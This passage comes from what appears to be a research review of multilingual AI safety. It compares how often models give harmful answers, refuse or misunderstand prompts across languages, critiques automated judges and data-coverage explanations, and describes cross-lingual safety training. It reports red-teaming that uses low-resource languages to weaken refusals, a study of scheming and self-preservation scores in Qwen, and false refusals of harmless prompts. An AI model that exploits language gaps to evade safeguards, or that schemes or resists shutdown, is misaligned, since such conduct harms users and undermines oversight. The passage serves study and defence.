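| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1 | 15.6 | 64.8 | 75.5 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
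| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

Grok 4 and Gemma 3 refused more often in the African languages, which suggests they were more cautious there. Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 also gave fewer harmful answers, but they deflected more rather than refusing more, so their lower harm rates are not good evidence of greater caution.

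The measured gap also depends on the choice of prompts. On 100 standard prompts, faithfully translated, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2.0 percent in English and an average of 4.4 percent in seven African languages. The English figure represents only two answers, so chance could explain the difference. On 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then adapted, the English rate was higher, at 19.8 percent compared with 12.2 percent in the African languages. The writers had discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. If they tested the prompts in English, as seems likely, they kept those that work well in English, which may have raised the English rate more than the others.

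### When incomprehension looks like safety

On average, the harm rate of the 16 models was almost the same in English (15.8 percent) and in the African languages (17.2 percent), but the refusal rate was 15 points lower in the African languages and the deflection rate was 14 points higher. Comparing only harm rates would miss this change. In GPT-3.5, the harm rate was slightly lower in the African languages than in English, although refusals dropped from 56 to 18 percent.

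Human judges found the same problem in a smaller study. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 2,160 answers, 120 for each model in each language. They recorded separately whether an answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

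| Model | Harmful (%): English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Understood (%): English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 28 | 99 | 8 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 46 | 82 | 8 | 50 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 68 | 28 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 74 | 31 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 23 | 50 | 72 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 12 | 98 | 92 | 98 |

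Qwen3 32B understood only 8 percent of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1 percent, yet Yoruba would appear to be its safest language if we counted only harmful answers. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it was more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer as in English. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the Yoruba prompts in the sample. Some of its answers repeated the prompt, while Aya 101 sometimes repeated a greeting over and over. Aya 101 was trained on 101 languages, including Yoruba, so a model may not understand a language it nominally supports.

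The exception is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which understood 92 percent of the Yoruba prompts and still gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. But its refusal rate also fell, from 69 percent in English to 55 percent in Yoruba.

The comprehension scores also have problems. The native speakers scored GPT-4o mini as understanding 50 percent of the prompts in English and 72 percent in Yoruba, which is hardly credible. It refused 47 percent of the English prompts, and they may have counted many of those refusals as a lack of understanding. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B has more harmful answers than understood prompts, perhaps because an answer that repeats the prompt can include its abusive language. The large differences, such as 99 versus 8 percent, are more reliable than the exact values.

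Models can also have difficulty with a language when the request is in English and only the web page is in that language. The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested mentioned language difficulties in 9.0 percent of their answers about translated pages. A model may also misread a language it knows when people write it in Latin letters instead of its usual script.

### How reliable are automated judges?

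Most of these numbers depend on a language model that reads each answer and labels it. Researchers test such a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or of other judges. Simple agreement is misleading when nearly all answers are safe, because two judges who both label almost everything "safe" will agree most of the time whatever they do with the harmful answers. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

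kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be low even when two judges agree on almost every answer. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had two judges look for harmful content in about 2,700 answers from GPT-5.4-mini to prompts that mixed English, Chinese and Spanish. The judges agreed on 99.2 percent of the answers, but the kappa was 0.08 because one judge flagged 5 answers, the other flagged 19, and only one answer was flagged by both.

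The choice of judge can also affect how dangerous a model looks. In a pilot test, Zhou and colleagues gave the same answers from Gemini to two judges. One rated 6.4 percent harmful and the other 17.4 percent. Refusals are easier to recognise than harm. When people checked 185 answers from the main experiment, the two judges agreed with them about refusal on 182 and 183 answers, and about harm on 178 and 177.

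A judge that is too strict or too lenient does not necessarily distort the safety gap. In the pilot, a difference between two types of prompt was 11.5 points with one judge and 9.9 with the other, a much smaller change than in the overall rate. Such errors mostly cancel out if the judge makes them equally often in both languages. They create a false gap if it makes them more often in one:

measured harm rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers wrongly flagged

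Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time in both English and Yoruba, and that the judge catches 90 percent of them in both languages. But the judge also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers in English and 8 percent in Yoruba. The measured rates are then 9.9 percent in English and 16.2 percent in Yoruba, a gap of 6.3 points even though the true rates are equal.

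Judges seem to be less reliable in some languages than in others. Akinode and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with the majority vote of three native speakers on answers from five models. The judge agreed with the majority on 80 percent of the Swahili answers, 70 percent of the Hausa answers and only 57 to 61 percent of the Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba answers. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better overall. The study made no such comparison for English, so the size of the drop from English is unknown. The deflection rates in *TukaBench* are therefore rough estimates.

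Zhang and colleagues report much better agreement, between 93 and 97 percent, but with only two labels, safe and unsafe. Their human check covered 30 answers per language, and the two researchers who did most of it relied on Google Translate for languages such as Swahili and Javanese. Agreement among three automated judges on a larger set, measured with a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.80 in Korean, 0.78 in English and 0.66 in Javanese.

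Researchers often don't check a language model's reliability as a judge in the language they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual research. In 23 of them, the researchers checked the judge against people or known correct labels, but sometimes only in English, where its reliability is least in doubt. In eight, they did not test the judge at all. Only four papers concerned safety, so most of this evidence comes from tasks such as translation and summarising.

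Two labels can also be too few to describe real answers. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other places tested two open-weight models in ten languages, and people checked the automated judge's work. They found that answers in Cantonese, Malay and Swahili sometimes began with a warning and then gave partly harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. A program that searches for word-for-word translations of typical English refusals could miss these indirect refusals.

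### What a sound measurement must report

For each language, a study should give at least these figures:

- the shares of harmful prompts that led to harmful answers, refusals and incomprehension
- the rate of false refusals on harmless prompts, preferably ones that closely resemble the harmful prompts
- the share of translations that native speakers checked, and how many were faulty
- the judge's agreement with native speakers, separately for refusal and for harm

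Without the second figure, a model that refuses everything in Yoruba would look perfect. Averaging the last figure over all languages is not very useful, because good agreement in English can hide poor agreement in Amharic.

Measurement error also depends on the number of prompts and how many times each is run. With 100 prompts and a true harm rate of 10 percent, chance will often move the measured rate by as much as 6 points in either direction. More prompts reduce this error, and running each prompt several times shows which answers are stable. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave mixed results for the same prompt more often in low-resource languages, so a single answer is least informative in those languages. Vij and colleagues based their findings on one run per language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar results.

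A second judge is easy to add, and the government bodies used two in their next joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). But two judges can share the same weakness in a language, and then only native speakers can detect it. The 33 papers in the review covered only three languages of sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba) and no indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands.

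## Does the amount of pretraining data explain the gap?

A shortage of pretraining text, the explanation researchers give most often, probably accounts for part of the safety gap, but the amount of text alone predicts a model's safety poorly. *Apertus* (2025) lists by language the web text used to train Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. Polish and Dutch have almost equal shares, yet one Apertus model gave harmful answers to 19.5 percent of harmful requests in Polish and 7.2 percent in Dutch.

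The hypothesis is that, other things being equal, a model is less safe in languages with less text in its pretraining data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* lists several studies in which researchers call limited pretraining coverage the main obstacle to carrying safety from one language to another. In one of them, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that safety training helped mostly in languages with plenty of pretraining text.

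### Three ways scarce text could weaken safety

Each of these predicts a different kind of failure:

- The model understands the language poorly. It should then also fail at harmless tasks, and many of its answers to harmful requests should be off-topic.
- The model understands the request, but its internal activity is too unlike the activity for the same request in English to set off a refusal. It should then give fluent, harmful answers.
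- The model detects the harm but cannot write a refusal in the language. It should then refuse normally when it may answer in English.

Poor understanding could explain the weak protections in the small open-weight models that Nawal and colleagues tested, which often could not state the goal of a request in a low-resource language. The commercial models understood most requests but still gave far more harmful answers in Igbo than in English, which suggests that the requests did not trigger a refusal. Similarly, Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba, although native speakers judged that it understood most of the Yoruba prompts.

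There is less evidence that models cannot write the refusal. The commercial models were already less cautious in Igbo when deciding whether to fetch a page, which takes little writing.

### How much text does a language have?

Developers rarely publish the language mix of their pretraining data, so researchers use proxies. Some use a language's share of Common Crawl or its size in a cleaned collection such as mC4 or the newer FineWeb2. Others use existing tiers, such as the six classes that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, which are based on how much labelled and unlabelled data a language has.

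Estimates of how much pretraining data a language has can vary widely, even between collections that both come from Common Crawl. *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024) reports 40 billion tokens of Chinese and 146 billion of Portuguese in mC4. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports 544 billion words of Chinese and 110 billion of Portuguese in FineWeb2. Chinese therefore has about a quarter as much text as Portuguese in mC4 but about five times as much in FineWeb2.

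Comparisons of how much data languages have also depend on the unit of measurement. Japanese has 26 percent more words than German in FineWeb2 but 19 percent fewer documents, and the two take up almost the same disk space. Hindi and Croatian each have about 20.6 million documents in the Apertus list, but *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) gives 130 billion bytes for Hindi and 39 billion for Croatian, partly because Hindi's Devanagari characters take three bytes each.

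Sorting languages into resource tiers hides these differences, and studies place the same language in different tiers. Nawal and colleagues grouped Hindi with Chinese, apart from their low-resource languages, while a 2025 study of Hindi included in the review treats it as low-resource. The developers of Apertus count Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese among 20 high-resource languages. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) puts the same four in a medium- to low-resource group.

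By all these measures, text is extremely scarce for most languages. FineWeb2 covers more than 1,800 languages other than English, but those outside the 40 largest, including Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic, together account for only 2.4 percent of its documents.

### Two studies that link safety to data

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four languages of West Africa. The refusal rate fell from about 90 percent in English to about 35 percent in Igala, which has roughly two million speakers and hardly appears in language datasets. Faruna also calculated how much of the English refusal rate each language loses:

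drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

| Language | Refusal rate (%) | Drift as published | Drift from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published values don't follow from the formula. They are simply the English rate minus the other rate.

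Faruna argues that the order of the languages matches their presence in training data. But Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, so one prompt changes a rate by 7 points. Yoruba and Igbo differ by less than that, at 5 points, as do Hausa and Igala. Faruna also judged the amount of training data from each language's presence in research datasets, without counting text.

The drop from English is too large to dismiss as chance, but language may not be its only cause. The English prompts were blunt requests, while those in other languages presented the request as history, folklore or fiction. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain English phrases or had fewer than 20 words, so it could miss a longer refusal written in Hausa. An answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless, as Anyanwu and colleagues found with an earlier Gemini model in Yoruba.

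Truong and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues other goals while appearing to cooperate. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one model stages conversations with Qwen and another scores Qwen's behaviour from 1 to 10. Qwen's average score over five kinds of behaviour was 2.06 in Chinese, 2.08 in English, 2.63 in Spanish, 2.64 in Arabic, 2.65 in Portuguese and 3.16 in Vietnamese. The average for the last four languages was 34.2 percent higher than for the first two.

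That percentage depends heavily on one of the five behaviours, self-preservation, which scored 4.4 in Vietnamese and 3.4 in Spanish, but the minimum of 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic. Without self-preservation, the difference falls to 18 percent.

The statistical test also overstates the evidence. Truong and colleagues report a 1.9 percent probability that chance would produce such a difference, but they treated the 30 scores (five behaviours in six languages) as independent. If language made no difference, each of the 15 possible pairs of languages would be equally likely to have the two lowest averages, so English and Chinese would have them by chance about 7 percent of the time.

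Truong and colleagues also don't know the model's language mix. They inferred from technical reports on Qwen models that English and Chinese dominate it. They point out that the two languages may dominate the safety training as well, so the result cannot separate the effect of pretraining data from that of safety training. The result also concerns scheming, which is a different behaviour from answering a harmful request.

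Refusal rates differ widely even among languages with little text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, the language with the most text in FineWeb2, and a model can probably use much of what it learned from Russian text, which a count of Belarusian text alone would leave out. Compliance rates also don't show how many requests the model understood.

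### Similar data, different safety

Apertus allows a better test because the language mix of its pretraining data is public. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured how often eight open-weight models, three of them from the Apertus family, gave harmful answers in 60 languages. The researchers turned 200 harmful English requests into templates, translated the templates, and filled each one in different ways to get about 2,900 prompts per language. A guard model judged the answers.

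The table combines these results with the Apertus list of web documents. It groups the 59 languages other than English by each one's share of the non-English documents and gives each group's average percentage of harmful answers.

| Model | English | 19 languages with 1 to 13% of documents | 19 languages with 0.17 to 1% | 21 languages with less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 5.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
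| Apertus 8B | 6.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The list describes the two original Apertus models, 70B and 8B. It is only a proxy for the other three, whose data mixes may differ.

Among languages other than English, the amount of pretraining text makes almost no difference to Apertus 70B's harm rate. Languages with similar shares of the documents can have very different harm rates. Polish has 3.03 percent of the documents and Dutch 2.93 percent, but the harm rate is 19.5 percent in Polish and 7.2 percent in Dutch. Hungarian has 1.03 percent and Danish 0.94 percent, but the rate is 24.0 percent in Hungarian and 7.3 percent in Danish. Filtering is unlikely to explain this. The developers selected text for quality in all four languages, and they removed the most toxic documents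 in Polish and Dutch but not in Hungarian or Danish.

Dutch and Danish are close relatives of English, which may strengthen safety protections in those languages. But Gemma 4 31B shows the opposite pattern, with slightly lower harm rates in Polish and Hungarian than in Dutch and Danish.

Apertus 8B and 70B were trained on almost the same multilingual text, yet their harm rates also differ. In Hungarian, the harm rate was 10.4 percent for the 8B model and 24.0 percent for the 70B model. In Tagalog, it was 13.3 percent for the 8B model and 8.4 percent for the 70B model. Something other than the amount of text must account for these differences.

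Apertus v1.5 8B fits the hypothesis much better, since its harm rate rises steadily as text becomes scarcer. A comparison with the original 8B model suggests why:

| Language | Harmful answers (%): 8B | Harmful answers (%): v1.5 8B | False refusals (%): 8B | False refusals (%): v1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| German | 7.7 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 36.0 |
| Hausa | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
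| Yoruba | 9.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The new version became much more cautious in English and German, even with harmless prompts, but hardly more cautious in Hausa or Yoruba. This matches Shen and colleagues' finding that a model needs enough text in a language before safety training has much effect there. On this view, improving safety training in general can widen the gap, because it mainly helps languages that already have plenty of text. The comparison does not prove this, because the developers may also have changed the pretraining text between versions.

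These harm rates may also understate the effect of scarce data, because the study did not distinguish refusals from failures to understand the prompt. Apertus 70B refused 15.2 percent of the harmless prompts in English and none in Yoruba, so its 10.9 percent harm rate in Yoruba may reflect misunderstood prompts more than caution.

Harm rates also vary greatly between models in the same language. In Yoruba, they ranged from 0.7 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 16.8 percent for Olmo 3.1 32B. Qwen3.5-27B did not exceed 1.2 percent in any language, and on average it refused only 3.5 percent of the harmless prompts. A model can evidently give few harmful answers even in a language with little text on the web. But Qwen's developer, Alibaba, may have used far more Yoruba text than other developers, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the amount of data affects any one model.

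### When do languages come to share concepts?

If refusals depend on activity that languages share, it matters what makes a model develop that activity. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied this by training very small models (about two million parameters) on invented languages. The training text stated when and where people were born and died. The models learned some of these facts in both languages and others in only one. The researchers then asked the models, in the other language, for the facts they had learned in only one.

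All models recalled more than 99 percent of the facts in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent. To see why, the researchers compared the models' internal activity for the same fact in both languages:

unification score = average of (similarity between the two languages ÷ similarity within one language)

Across training runs, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that did badly went through an early phase in which their activity depended more on a sentence's language than on its meaning.

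Two conditions encouraged this separation. The language helped to predict the fact, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often, and the languages were easy to tell apart. Blum and colleagues changed each condition separately. When they added new facts so that every city and year appeared equally often in both languages, transfer improved, even though no additional fact appeared in both. When they fed the models single letters instead of whole words, which made the language harder to recognise, transfer improved again. Writing one of the languages in capital letters undid part of that gain.

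Ten times as many facts, or ten times as much training, made no difference to transfer. A developer who only adds more Yoruba text might therefore improve a model's Yoruba without linking it more closely to English.

Facts that appeared in both languages helped these small models, but the results for natural languages are less clear. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of *parallel text* (text paired with its translation). Shared activity appeared early in training and had no clear relationship to the amount of parallel text, which seemed to help only at the start. Natural languages already share names, numbers and borrowed words, so translations may add less than they do for invented languages.

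How a model represents a language also depends on which other languages it learns, not only on that language's share of the training text. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with models that also learned one of eight other languages, and found that they represented English differently even when they had trained on the same English documents.

All three studies concern facts or general representations, and none tests refusals. A model might recall a birthplace across languages but refuse harmful requests in only some of them, or the reverse. Most of the facts in the small models paired a person with a place or year, and recalling such a pair is far simpler than judging whether a request is harmful.

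### The experiment that is missing

To settle whether the amount of pretraining data explains the gap, researchers would have to train the same model several times with different amounts of text in a language such as Swahili, give every version the same safety training, and compare how often each one refuses, gives harmful answers or fails to understand the prompt. No known study has done this. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that controlled comparisons of pretraining and safety-training coverage are still needed.

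*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the languages in the pretraining text, but measured how well the models predict text, not how safe they are. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) kept the design of the safety training the same and varied its language. Llama models that learned refusals in other languages tended to give harmful answers most often in Latvian and Lithuanian, the languages in the study with the least text. This supports the idea that the amount of data matters, but the differences were small, with harm rates below 5 percent in every language. Latvian and Lithuanian also differ from the other languages in ways besides the amount of text.

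The full experiment would be expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one. Apertus and Olmo have public training data and code, so researchers could change one language's share of the data and keep everything else the same.

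## Does safety training in too few languages explain it?

A lack of safety training outside English probably explains much of the gap in languages a model already understands, and less of it in languages the model barely knows. The first direct test, in 2024, suggested that extra safety training does little for low-resource languages. A 2026 method improved safety far more, even in languages left out of the training, but its main results do not show whether the models also began to refuse more harmless requests.

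The hypothesis is that a model has learned a language well enough to recognise a harmful request in it, but has not been trained to refuse in that language. *All Languages Matter* made a similar argument in 2023, calling for safety training to catch up with models' abilities in languages other than English. If this is right, a safety gap should appear even in languages with plenty of pretraining text, and more safety training should close it without further pretraining.

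The results for the open-weight model Olmo 3.1 32B fit the first prediction. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, it gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests but to 13.7 percent of the translated versions. The rate of harmful answers rose in nearly every language, not just those with little text. However, the translated versions also had some of their wording replaced. A model trained on little text in any language but English would also show the same pattern.

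### How English-centred is safety work?

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from language technology conferences and workshops. Even non-English languages with plenty of text received minimal attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. Studies of English often didn't properly document which language they covered.

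A second review, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), examined 207 studies and found that 189 dealt only or mainly with English. The other 18, or 8.7 percent, meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The search covered only publications in English, so it could have missed work published in other languages, such as Chinese or Spanish.

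Safety data is also harder to produce than most training data. Native speakers who can write realistic harmful requests are expensive to recruit, and language models often refuse to translate such requests. This is one reason *How I Aligned Your Model* relied on templates.

Publications are only indirect evidence of how companies train their models. Meta, for instance, did not disclose which languages it used in the safety training of Llama 2 (2023). In a finished product, the weakness may instead come from filters outside the model. It is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

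### The first direct test

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, began by measuring the gap in GPT-4. They translated harmful English requests with a program, translated the answers back, and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers. From these they calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

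The harmful rate was between 0 and 2 percent in nine high-resource languages, and ranged from 25 percent in Halh Mongolian to 38 percent in Igbo in nine low-resource ones. The average of the nine low-resource rates is 30 percent, although the paper's summary gives 35 percent and Lucas and colleagues repeat that figure. Because these rates exclude irrelevant answers, the harmful share of all answers in the low-resource languages was lower, at about 22 percent.

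To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 before any safety training. They then machine-translated a public English safety dataset so that every language had the same amount of data. The high-resource group consisted of English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource group of Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. They used the data in two ways:

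- With *translated example answers*, the model learned to reproduce good answers to harmful requests in all ten languages.
- With *translated preference data*, a reward model learned from pairs of better and worse answers in all ten languages. Its scores then guided further training of the model that had already learned from the examples.

For comparison, they also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version.

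| Training | Harmful rate (%): high-resource | Harmful rate (%): low-resource | Following rate (%): high-resource | Following rate (%): low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Translated example answers | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Translated preference data | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

All three kinds of training helped less in the low-resource languages. Training on example answers lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource group and 9.8 points in the low-resource group. The paper gives 23.0 points for the high-resource group, but each of its three high-resource reductions is exactly 3 points too large, apparently because Shen and colleagues subtracted from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4 percent.

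They also trained the model on example answers in one language at a time. Examples in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and examples in a low-resource language helped in neither group.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably originates in pretraining. Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages. After training on equal amounts of safety data for each group, the rates differed. An imbalance in the safety data could not have caused this difference, so they suspect that the model had seen too little text in the low-resource languages during pretraining to benefit from the safety training.

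But the data may have been worse in some languages than in others, even though the amounts were equal. One translation program produced the training examples, the test requests and the English versions of the answers, and it probably makes more mistakes in Kamba than in French. Shen and colleagues had no budget to have people check the translations thoroughly.

A more serious problem is that, after training on example answers, about 72 percent of the model's answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 20 percent of all its answers in those languages were harmful both before and after the training, while refusals rose from about 5 to 8 percent. The hypothesis concerns a model that understands a request but has not learned to refuse it, and this model mostly did not understand the requests.

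The paper's only direct test of pretraining gives its conclusion little support. Shen and colleagues repeated the training on example answers using ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on text in several languages. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than with Llama 2 in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

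### Why does a reward model at chance teach nothing?

The preference data helped less than the example answers, so Shen and colleagues examined the reward model. It picked the better of two answers 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. A technique meant to strengthen the reward model raised these figures only to 65.9 and 49.9 percent.

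Lucas and colleagues built their argument on this result at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Their slides compare three stages. Before safety training, the model differs only modestly between languages. The reward model is no better than chance in low-resource languages, and the gap between languages widens sharply in the finished model. Their paper takes the numbers for all three stages from Shen and colleagues, so this is not a second measurement. In the paper, Lucas and colleagues ask other researchers to replicate the main figures. They also state that accuracy stays at chance regardless of model size, but an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model can't show that.

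A reward model at chance teaches nothing because its wrong judgements cancel out its right ones. Suppose that a model writes two answers to each of 1,000 harmful requests in Hausa, one a refusal and the other harmful. The reward model scores both, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. Whenever the refusal scores higher, the model moves a little towards refusing. Whenever the harmful answer scores higher, the model moves a little towards complying. If all these steps are the same size and the reward model is right with probability p, the average movement per request is

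movement towards refusing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At 63.3 percent accuracy, 633 of every 1,000 steps move the model towards refusing and 367 move it away, a net gain of 266. At 49.4 percent, 494 steps move it towards refusing and 506 move it away, a net loss of 12. More requests don't help at the lower accuracy, because they add steps in both directions at almost the same rate.

In practice, the training steps differ in size. Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, not by how much, so a reward model that is right half the time could still be useful for training if its score gaps were larger when it was right than when it was wrong. The model being trained may also learn to refuse harmful requests in languages where the reward model works, and carry some of that over to Hausa.

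The reward model's chance-level scores do not fully explain what went wrong in the experiment, either. Preference training started from the model that had learned from example answers and made it worse in both groups of languages. The harmful rate rose from 70.6 to 78.0 percent in the low-resource languages and from 57.4 to 66.0 percent in the high-resource ones, even though the reward model was right more often than not in the high-resource group. Training on example answers, which involves no reward model, had already worked less well in the low-resource languages.

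Other studies suggest that reward models become unreliable only in languages with very little text. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages. The ten best averaged 68 to 84 percent accuracy, and their accuracy on safety was about six points lower than in English. Across all the models, average accuracy ranged from 62.8 percent in Arabic to 68.7 percent in Portuguese. These figures are well above chance, but none of the 23 languages has as little text as Hausa or Igbo.

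In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Indian languages with much less text. They had a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B score a safe and an unsafe answer to a request about car theft. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi. But in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, the safe answer scored −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. By the standard formula for reward models, this gives the safe answer only a 23 percent chance of being preferred. Across many answers in Bodo, the scores for safe and unsafe ones overlapped heavily.

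The same study suggests that pretraining may not be the only obstacle. The researchers added well-chosen examples from related languages with more available text, such as Hindi, to the reward models' input. Accuracy rose by 12.8 percent in Bodo with one reward model and by 24.2 percent in Santali with another. The reward models themselves did not change, so they must have already been more capable in these languages than their ordinary scores indicated.

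### Newer ways to teach refusals in many languages

*MPO* uses the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers in the model's dominant language, usually English, to train the model to prefer safe answers just as strongly in other languages. It does not rely on a separate judgement of safety in each language, but it still requires pairs of answers in every language.

The method of Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, needs only translated requests. The model learns from English comparisons which answers are safe. At the same time, a second training goal pushes it to process a request in the same way whatever the language:

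1. The model reads one request in ten languages.
2. For each language, the method takes the model's internal activity at the last token and turns it into an arrow of length one.
3. It measures how far the ten arrows depart from a single shared direction.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce that departure.

To measure the departure, Bu and colleagues put the arrows side by side in a matrix and calculate its *singular values*, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If all the arrows lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The penalty is

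consistency loss = −log [e^(σ₁/τ) ÷ (e^(σ₁/τ) + e^(σ₂/τ) + …)]

where τ is a fixed setting. With only two languages whose arrows have a similarity of c (the cosine of the angle between them), σ₁ is √(1 + c) and σ₂ is √(1 − c). If τ is 1, the penalty is 0.60 for a similarity of 0.2 and falls to 0.22 when the arrows coincide. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary English safety loss and a weighted version of this penalty.

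Bu and colleagues tested two models on MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts that Zhang and colleagues also used. In this test, training covered English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, but not Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai or Vietnamese.

| Model | Safety training added | Harmful answers (%): trained languages | Harmful answers (%): languages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 17.3 | 8.1 |
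| | English comparisons only | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| | *MPO* | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| | English comparisons and consistency | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| | English comparisons only | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| | *MPO* | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| | English comparisons and consistency | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The gains carried over almost completely to the languages left out of training. But this was a fairly easy test, because Qwen already gave few harmful answers in those languages and English comparisons alone had more than halved the rate. Shen and colleagues class only one of the five, Javanese, as low-resource. In Javanese, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell from 10.2 percent to 4.1 percent with English comparisons and to 0.3 percent (a single prompt) with the consistency goal.

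The largest gains come from a second test, on requests similar to those used in training. Qwen's share of safe answers in Swahili was 6.1 percent at first, 7.2 percent after training on English comparisons and 92.8 percent with the consistency goal. In Kurdish, the corresponding shares were 12.2, 17.2 and 97.2 percent.

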